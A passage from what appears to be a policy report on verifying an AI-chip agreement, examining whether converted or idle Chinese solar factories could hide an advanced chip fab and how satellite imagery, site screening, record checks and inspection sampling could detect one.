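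The slower part of this schedule has partly commercial causes, which would not have delayed a government in a hurry. According to Chiang and Li, ROHM cut its investment because demand for electric cars was weak. ROHM's results presentation of May 2026 lists Kunitomi among its sites for making wafers and devices, but also reports a net loss of 158 billion yen for the year, mainly because of write-downs on silicon carbide assets.

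Silicon carbide power devices typically have features about half a micrometer to a micrometer wide, which is 12 to 25 times the width of the lines an immersion scanner can print. A floor rated VC-C or VC-D is enough for making them. Kunitomi therefore shows how quickly a company can prepare a large existing building for clean production, but it provides little evidence about whether such a building could support advanced lithography.

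### What the conversions show about advanced logic

The table sets the two conversions beside the fab that PSMC built from scratch at Tongluo.

| | Zhunan | Kunitomi | Tongluo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous use | Crystalline-silicon cells and modules | Thin-film panels | New building |
| New product | 200 mm silicon chips | Silicon carbide wafers and power devices | 300 mm silicon chips |
| Feature size or chip class | Usually 110–350 nanometers for such fabs | Usually 0.5–1 micrometer for such devices | 28- to 55-nanometer class |
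| Time to production | At most 38 months from purchase | 12 months to trial production, 29 to planned device production | 38 months from groundbreaking to trial production |

PSMC had experience of converting a solar plant, yet it built a new plant to make 28-nanometer chips on 300 mm wafers, which suggests that a solar plant may not suit such a fab. However, PSMC planned to make 50,000 wafers a month, ten times the output of the reference hidden fab, and few existing buildings of any kind would have been suitable. A much smaller fab might fit in a building that could not have housed PSMC's.

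These cases show that a solar building can become a chip plant, but not that it could become an advanced logic fab. No public example comes within three generations of the 7-nanometer class. The building is still a smaller obstacle than the scanners, because the remaining work is engineering that could probably be done with enough money and time: more height or a wider layout, better foundations under the scanners, and new air and water systems.

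Both conversions were also public. The sellers announced the sales, local officials published plans, and the buyers told investors what they intended to make. A hidden conversion would have to avoid these disclosures while still bringing in builders and specialist contractors. The precedents are therefore better evidence of how long the work takes than of whether it could be kept secret.

### What construction would look like from above

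Solar plants and chip fabs resemble each other in satellite images. Monosoff notes many similarities between the layouts of a 50 MW solar plant and a 200 mm chip plant. Both have a main production building, a separate utilities building, a gas tank yard, and offices. An analyst is more likely to learn something from changes to a site than from its general appearance.

Raising a roof would be the easiest change to spot. Shadows reveal a building's height, because the length of a shadow is

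s = h/tan θ

where h is the height and θ the angle of the sun above the horizon. With the sun at 30°, raising a hall from 10 to 20 meters would lengthen its shadow from about 17 to 35 meters. Ordinary commercial satellite images can easily show this, and few solar upgrades would need the extra height.

Digging a subfab under an existing hall would keep the roof at the same level, but the excavated soil would have to be hauled away or piled up. A basement of 8,000 square meters, 5 meters deep, produces 40,000 cubic meters of soil, or about 50,000 once it has loosened. At 10 cubic meters a truck, that is 5,000 loads, or 55 a day for three months. Dump trucks look different from the container trucks that carry panels, though their number alone might not stand out, since a 10 GW module factory sends out roughly 60 truckloads of panels a day. If the soil were piled 5 meters high, it would cover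 a hectare.

A fab fitted into an existing building without changing its height or foundations would show little beyond new outdoor equipment, which a new cell line could mostly explain. Tall halls and solar plants with several strong floors, where the lower level could serve as the subfab, therefore deserve the closest attention. Narrowing the search this way is important because China has many idle solar buildings.

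A state could avoid conversion by building a new "solar" plant to chip standards from the start. The most useful images of such a plant would be from the months before the roof went on, when a thick slab on closely spaced columns would be visible. Monosoff remarks that nobody would put up a chip-style building for new solar production because it would cost too much, so the structure would be hard to explain as a solar plant. Archived images might still reveal it years after the building was finished.

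Verifiers could test how much satellites would reveal by having analysts study old images of Zhunan and Kunitomi. The dates of both purchases are known, so the analysts could compare the sites before and after without being told which changes were for chip production. If they could not distinguish the conversions from ordinary solar upgrades, verifiers should rely more on building permits, contractors' records and visits.

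## Whether China's solar industry is too large to check

China's solar output is enormous, but inspectors would only need to visit the sites that could plausibly hold a fab, which probably number in the hundreds. If they had the right to enter, they could visit every one within months. Without that right, they would depend on records, many of which the Chinese government controls.

### Capacity and output

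Zhang Weijia reports that, by the Chinese solar association's count, plants in China could make more than 1,500 GW of wafers and 1,400 GW of cells a year at the end of 2025. That was 96.2% of the world's wafer capacity and 91.3% of its cell capacity. Ingot capacity is rarely reported separately because most companies that grow ingots also slice them into wafers.

Much of this capacity is idle. The table combines the association's capacity figures with 2025 output from IEA PVPS and early 2026 output from TaiyangNews' *CPIA: China's H1 2026 Solar PV Installations Drop 66% YoY*. The 2025 module figures come from TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. Utilization is output divided by capacity at the end of 2025, with the half-year output doubled.

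| Stage | Capacity | Output in 2025 | Output, January–June 2026 | Utilization in 2025 | Utilization in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 3.5 million tonnes | 1.3 million tonnes | 538,000 tonnes | 37% | 31% |
| Ingots and wafers | 1,500 GW | 680 GW | 293 GW | 45% | 39% |
| Cells | 1,400 GW | 660 GW | 261 GW | 47% | 37% |
| Modules | 1,089 GW | 575 GW | 201 GW | 53% | 37% |

Other counts give different totals. ITRPV assumes the world could make a little over 1,230 GW of wafers and 1,260 GW of cells at the end of 2025, which is less than the association counts in China alone. The association's figure fits better with pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025), which puts Chinese wafer capacity at 1,349 GW a year earlier. Closed lines may explain part of the gap, since one count can include a line that another leaves out. Even output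 is uncertain. IEA PVPS gives 620 GW of modules for 2025, 8% more than the figure in the table, although both cite the same association.

Clean Investment Monitor's *Tracking Global Clean Technology Investment* instead follows individual factories through company announcements, regulatory filings and the trade press. Its researchers, from Rhodium Group and MIT, warn that official estimates of investment can be inflated, but their figure for China's share of world cell capacity, 92%, is almost the same as the association's.

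### How many sites

A verifier needs a list of addresses. The number of sites, though not their locations, can be estimated roughly from capacity totals in gigawatts. If a typical cell plant makes 5 to 10 GW a year, China has 140 to 280 of them. If a typical ingot and wafer plant makes 10 to 20 GW a year, there are another 75 to 150. The total is about 215 to 430 sites, and the calculations below assume 400.

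The true number could be lower, because some sites make both wafers and cells, or higher, because many older plants are small. Adding polysilicon and module plants might bring the total to around 700. The Clean Investment Monitor works facility by facility, which suggests that outsiders could replace this estimate with a list, at least for announced plants.

Sites also differ greatly in size. According to pv magazine's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) found one wafer plant in Inner Mongolia that could meet the solar demand of the European Union and India combined. Such a plant has many halls, and an inspector who saw a tenth of them would have a tenth of the chance of finding a fab there as one who saw them all. The number of halls may therefore be a better measure of the inspection work than the number of sites.

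Ingot plants tend to be in provinces with cheap electricity, such as Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Yunnan and Sichuan. Cell plants are more common in and around the Yangtze delta, in Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. Much of China's chip industry is there too, so a hidden fab would be close to engineers, gas suppliers and repair firms. A verifier who had to set priorities could reasonably start with the delta's cell plants.

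### Closures and empty factories

The industry has been losing money for several years. The IEA found that more than 90% of major Chinese solar manufacturers have net losses, according to the November 2026 article *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses*. *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 40 smaller companies that have gone bankrupt, been bought or disappeared. Larger companies are merging too. TaiyangNews reports that TCL Solar, formerly TCL Zhonghuan, recently took control of its rival DAS Solar.

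Government policy is also pushing the industry to consolidate. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (September 2026) described new standards on energy use and cost accounting meant to speed this up and to stop companies from selling below cost. China also ended its export tax rebates for wafers, cells and modules in April. Wang Bohua, an adviser to the solar association, expects this to drive out weaker companies, according to Zhang Weijia.

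Companies are also reducing their factory staff. Eco-Business' *Behind the layoffs in China's solar industry* describes firms automating production and moving workers from the factory floor to sales and more advanced products. Former employees could help a verifier because they know what each hall contained when they left.

Some planned plants will never be built. Xiao (2026) reports in *Binhai Energy terminates 15GW ingot/cell manufacturing plant, redirects resources to battery sector* that the company cancelled a project in Inner Mongolia for 10 GW of ingots and 5 GW of cells. Canadian Solar halted a 14 GW wafer project and sold an older cell line in the spring of 2026, according to another edition of TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. A list compiled from announcements would therefore include sites with no factory, and machines it lists may have been moved elsewhere.

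No public count of empty solar factories seems to exist. If cell plants ran at 37% of capacity in early 2026, about 880 GW of capacity was unused. That equals the capacity of 88 to 176 plants of 5 to 10 GW each, but much of it is in plants that still run some of their lines.

Local governments own some of the empty buildings. The Nightly's *China is pumping out twice as many solar panels* describes local governments that finance and build solar factories, lease them to companies and later sell them. Eging PV's plant in Chuzhou, Anhui province, shows how this arrangement can fail. pv magazine reports that the company announced a 10.3 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) complex in 2022, with 10 GW each of wafers, cells and modules. It completed 7.5 GW of cell lines, never built the wafer and module lines, and began shutting down in stages in October 2024. In December 2025, the local authority was considering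 ending the agreement and claiming rent and construction costs from the company.

A government that wanted to hide a fab could thus find a building it already owned, with a power supply and drains suited to cell production. It would not have to persuade a private company to give up a working plant. But the Chuzhou dispute also left a public record, because Eging PV is listed in Shanghai and had to tell investors what it had built, when it stopped and what the authority was claiming.

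### A solar company's building in Changzhou

Most empty solar buildings will probably go to ordinary businesses. In Changzhou, Jiangsu, for example, a battery maker planned to lease space from a solar company, Jiangsu Zhigao. An environmental impact report published by the Wujin District Government gives the area as 12,241 square meters and the investment as 134 million yuan, or about $19 million. The lease shows how easily such space can change industries, although this building may never have held a solar line.

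The battery maker expected to fit out the building in one month, whereas the conversion at Kunitomi took a year to reach even trial production. A vacated solar building that contractors are still fitting out after six months would therefore deserve a closer look, whatever its new tenant claims to make.

The planned electricity use is also far too low for a fab. The battery plant would use 7 million kWh a year, an average of 0.8 MW, while the reference hidden fab would use at least 9.6 MW. The battery plant's planned water use, 19,000 cubic meters a year, is too low as well. A 300 mm chip wafer commonly takes around 8 cubic meters of water, so the hidden fab would use about 480,000 cubic meters a year.

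When a battery maker takes over a solar plant, the building may drop off any list of solar plants, even though its halls and utilities are the same. A verifier who watches only solar companies would then miss it, so the building should stay on the list when its tenant changes.

### Whether idle plants make better cover

An idle solar plant has real advantages for someone building and running a hidden fab. It provides space without sacrificing solar output, and it has no solar workers who might notice a locked hall. It also has no cell line running, so there are no pumps or exhaust fans from one to shake the floor or pollute the air.

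An idle plant has little output to explain the activity of a hidden fab. A fab of this size would probably need several hundred staff, regular deliveries of gases and chemicals, and power day and night. Oman Observer's *China rules solar energy, but its industry at home is in trouble* describes a closed factory of the solar company Sunzone, which had once employed 360 people. The owner had removed the machines, and only a security guard still worked there. If a few hundred people were commuting to a plant like that, neighbors would notice, and an analyst counting cars in satellite images might too.

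A busy plant's traffic and power use would hide a good deal of a chip fab's activity, but the plant has little spare room, and the many employees and suppliers who pass through might notice the fab.

A half-idle plant probably offers the best cover. The company could keep one cell hall running to explain the staff and deliveries, and declare another closed or under renovation. Such plants are common at the utilization rates of early 2026. A high ratio of electricity to output is also weakest as evidence of a hidden fab at these plants, though the minimum-load test would still work whenever the solar line stopped.

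At present, an operator could plausibly explain new equipment at a solar site as part of a renovation. TCL Solar plans to spend 2.6 billion yuan converting 20 GW of cell capacity and 25 GW of module capacity to back-contact designs by the end of March 2027, according to TaiyangNews. But such projects are becoming rarer. According to the Clean Investment Monitor, world investment in solar manufacturing fell from $100 billion in 2023 to $31 billion in 2025, and China accounted for most of the decline. A solar site that receives a lot of new equipment therefore stands out more than it would have three years ago.

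### How many visits it would take

Suppose that one of N sites contains a hidden fab and that inspectors visit n of them at random. If they always recognize a fab when they visit one, the chance of finding it is

P = n/N

If one of 400 sites hides a fab, visiting 20 of them gives inspectors a 5% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance takes 360 visits. These figures assume that inspectors always recognize the fab when they visit it. That is reasonable if they can enter every hall, because a solar plant has no use for lithography scanners, but not if the company can keep doors locked.

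Repeated visits improve the odds. With 40 visits a year and a new random selection each year, the chance of finding the fab within t years is

P = 1 − (1 − 40/400)^t

which is 41% after five years. Skipping sites already visited would raise this to 50%, as long as the fab had been there from the beginning. But a hider could then wait for a visit and move in afterward, knowing that inspectors would not return for years. New selections are safer.

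Even visiting every site would be manageable for an international inspectorate, if it had the funding and China agreed to the visits. Twenty teams that each inspected two sites a week would finish 400 in ten weeks, although the largest sites would take longer. For comparison, the IAEA carries out around 3,000 inspections and other field visits a year, at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

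A screen could reduce the work by using records to pick out suspicious sites. Two error rates determine how useful it is. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent sites that it flags, and the miss rate, m, is the chance that it fails to flag the fab. With 400 sites and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags about

0.05 × 399 ≈ 20

innocent sites, plus the guilty one if it works. Inspectors who visit all the flagged sites then find the fab with probability 1 − m. If the screen misses half of all fabs, 20 or so visits still give a 50% chance, ten times better than the same number at random.

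Inspectors could follow up with random visits to sites that the screen had cleared. The table shows roughly how many total visits they would have to plan for a 90% chance of finding the fab, assuming a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Miss rate of the screen | 200 sites | 400 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 20% | 105 | 210 | 525 |
| 50% | 162 | 324 | 810 |
| 90% | 179 | 358 | 894 |
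| No screen | 180 | 360 | 900 |

The quality of the screen matters more than the number of sites. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would need only 50 visits for 1,000 sites if the screen had a 10% miss rate, but 105 visits for 200 sites if it had a 20% miss rate. In the second case, visiting the flagged sites would not be enough to reach 90%, and each random visit to the rest would add very little.

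Combining two mediocre screens can catch more fabs. Suppose one screen uses electricity data and the other uses equipment purchases, each misses half of all fabs, and their errors are unrelated. If inspectors visit every site that either screen flags, the miss rate falls to 25%, and the number of innocent sites they visit rises from 20 to about 39. In practice the errors may well be related, because a government that falsified one set of records would try to falsify the other to match.

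The miss rate is also hard to know in advance. Someone hiding a fab who understood the screen would choose a site that passed it, so a test on randomly chosen factories would understate the miss rate. Verifiers could have a separate team use real records from declared chip plants and solar plants to try to design a fab that would pass the screen. They should also keep some visits random, since a hider cannot choose a site to avoid those.

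Most flagged sites would be innocent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the sector contains a hidden fab, and that the screen would miss one 20% of the time. The expected number of hidden fabs among the flagged sites is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, against 20 innocent sites, so a given flagged site has about a 1 in 250 chance of being a hidden fab. No government would accept that as credible evidence of a violation. The screen would therefore be valuable if an agreement allowed a few dozen routine visits a year without an accusation, but almost useless if it required such evidence before each visit, as the IAEA's older arrangements did in practice.

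### Records for a screen

Environmental impact reports are probably the richest public source. The Changzhou report gives the building's address and coordinates to a fraction of a second of arc, the owner's property certificate number, the construction period, and the planned use of water and electricity. It also lists the local rules the project has to meet, including the industrial zone's bans on metal treatment that includes electroplating and on heavily polluting wet etching by makers of optoelectronic materials. A fab that declared its copper plating baths might have trouble getting permission there.

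Pollution rules could also provide some measurements. The same report cites a Jiangsu plan to control fluoride in surface water. The plan groups solar plants with electronics and silicon materials as industries that release fluoride. Local authorities also want the more heavily regulated factories in the zone to install automatic monitors. Fluoride readings would not distinguish a fab from a cell line, because both use hydrofluoric acid, but fluoride coming from a supposedly idle plant would be a good reason to visit it.

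Impact reports describe plans, which companies often change. A screen that compared Eging PV's announced complex with the one it built would show a huge discrepancy with an innocent cause. To limit false alarms, the screen should mainly flag things that exceed the plan, such as extra power, equipment or exhaust stacks.

The industry ministry's list of approved solar manufacturers is easier to use but much less complete, because companies apply voluntarily. *光伏制造行业规范条件（2021年本）*, the 2021 edition of the ministry's guidelines, required applicants to go through the provincial authorities and to report on themselves regularly after approval. Officials, together with the industry association and testing bodies, could inspect them. A company that gave false information or refused an inspection would lose its place on the list and could not reapply for two years.

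The 2021 edition also required an applicant's output in the previous year to be at least half of its capacity. At the average utilization of early 2026, many honest companies would fail that test, so a company's absence from the list would mean little. It is modestly reassuring if a company is listed, because somebody has at least compared its claims with the guidelines. But approval covers a company's solar business and does not show what is in every building it owns.

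Filings by listed companies add details on capacity, closures, equipment spending and disputes, some of which auditors check. Meter data would be the best record for an idle or half-idle plant, but it is not public, so an agreement would have to give verifiers access to it. The new energy standards that Caixin Global describes may lead companies to measure and report their energy use more carefully, which would help if verifiers could see the results.

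### What a government could falsify

These records are most useful for detecting a fab that a company hides from its own government. But a hidden AI chip fab would more likely be the government's own project, and the government approves the impact reports, compiles the ministry's list, regulates the stock exchanges and owns the grid companies.

The simplest way to hide a renovation would be to publish nothing about it. China's environmental impact assessment law already waives some public consultation requirements for projects that must remain secret. A large renovation without a published report would be suspicious, but only if verifiers learned of it some other way. Alternatively, officials could approve a report on a fictitious solar upgrade and have the grid company supply matching meter readings. Verifiers could respond by installing their own meters at the substation.

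A government could also weaken the screen by making innocent plants look suspicious. If careless or deliberately distorted records raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%, inspectors would have to visit about 120 of the 400 sites instead of 20. They might not be able to tell sabotage from bad bookkeeping.

Official records can be wrong even when Beijing wants them to be accurate. Summarised Essays' *Illegal factories undermine China's solar overcapacity crackdown* (2026), a secondhand summary of a *South China Morning Post* story, describes makers of solar glass that built plants without a quota or exceeded their approved capacity, often with the tacit consent of local officials. It puts the excess at 5–10% of official production. If this is true, whole production lines can be missing from the national figures. But journalists learned about them, and the owners of solar glass plants have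 much less to hide than the operators of a secret chip fab would.

Records outside China are harder to alter than those inside it. China exported $17.2 billion worth of solar products in the first half of 2026, according to TaiyangNews, with Indonesia the largest buyer of cells and India the largest buyer of wafers. If a plant invented exports to explain its electricity use, they would be missing from foreign customs data, so sales within China would be easier to fake.

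Foreign auditors already enter some Chinese solar plants. TaiyangNews reports that the polysilicon maker Lihao recently obtained a certificate for tracing its products after an audit by the German company TÜV Rheinland. Such auditors trace materials and see what their host shows them, so they cannot replace inspectors. But their audits show that solar companies will admit outsiders when customers require it.

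A government would also find it difficult to change all the impact reports, property records, satellite images and company filings from before an agreement, because they would exist in many copies. A verifier should archive these records early and use them to establish what each building was like before anyone had a reason to disguise it.

Private ownership in the solar industry would also complicate a government's plans. S&P's Chinese ratings company notes that most solar manufacturers are private, unlike the state-dominated steel and coal industries, and that administrative control works less well on them. A government using a private plant would have to tell its owners and managers about the chip fabrication. Taking over a failed plant through a local government would avoid that, though the former staff and creditors would still be familiar with the building.

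### How Chinese chip plants have hidden their owners

The best-known case of concealment in China's chip industry involved hidden ownership rather than a disguised factory. In August 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, had warned its members that Huawei was building a network of chip plants under other companies' names. The association said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more, with about $30 billion in government support. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, so a plant in another company's name could buy equipment that Huawei could not.

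Some of the companies and plants were already publicly known. The United States had listed Pengxinwei, a Shenzhen chip company run by a former Huawei executive, in December 2022. In December 2024 it added several more companies that it linked to Huawei, including the chipmakers SwaySure and Pensun. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* used satellite images to trace the construction of three plants in Shenzhen's Guanlan district. It reported that Huawei ran one and that the other two belonged to SwaySure and the toolmaker SiCarrier. Some of the ownership links remain allegations.

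In November 2025 testimony, McGuire counted sixteen Chinese fabs that the United States had put on the Entity List because it judged that they were doing advanced production. He thinks such listings cannot keep up with China's fast construction and complex corporate structures, so he wants controls on the equipment itself, wherever in China it goes. A verifier has the same reason to track individual scanners instead of company names.

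These plants were openly chip plants, though people disagreed about who controlled them. Disguising them as solar plants would have made Huawei's problem worse, because a solar company ordering chip tools would have drawn more attention from foreign suppliers than an unknown chip company did.

An agreement on AI chips would change this incentive. If inspectors monitored every declared chip plant, hiding the owner would no longer be enough, and a government would have to hide the fab itself. The Huawei case is therefore weak evidence that nobody would use a solar plant as cover in the future. It is also weak because we only know about concealment that failed.

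The case is better evidence of how such secrets get out. A trade group, journalists, export-control officials and satellite analysts all helped expose the network, which was public knowledge within about a year of the start of the main construction. A fab in a solar plant would give satellite analysts less to see, but it would still need several hundred machines and people to install and repair them, many of whom would know exactly what they were working on.
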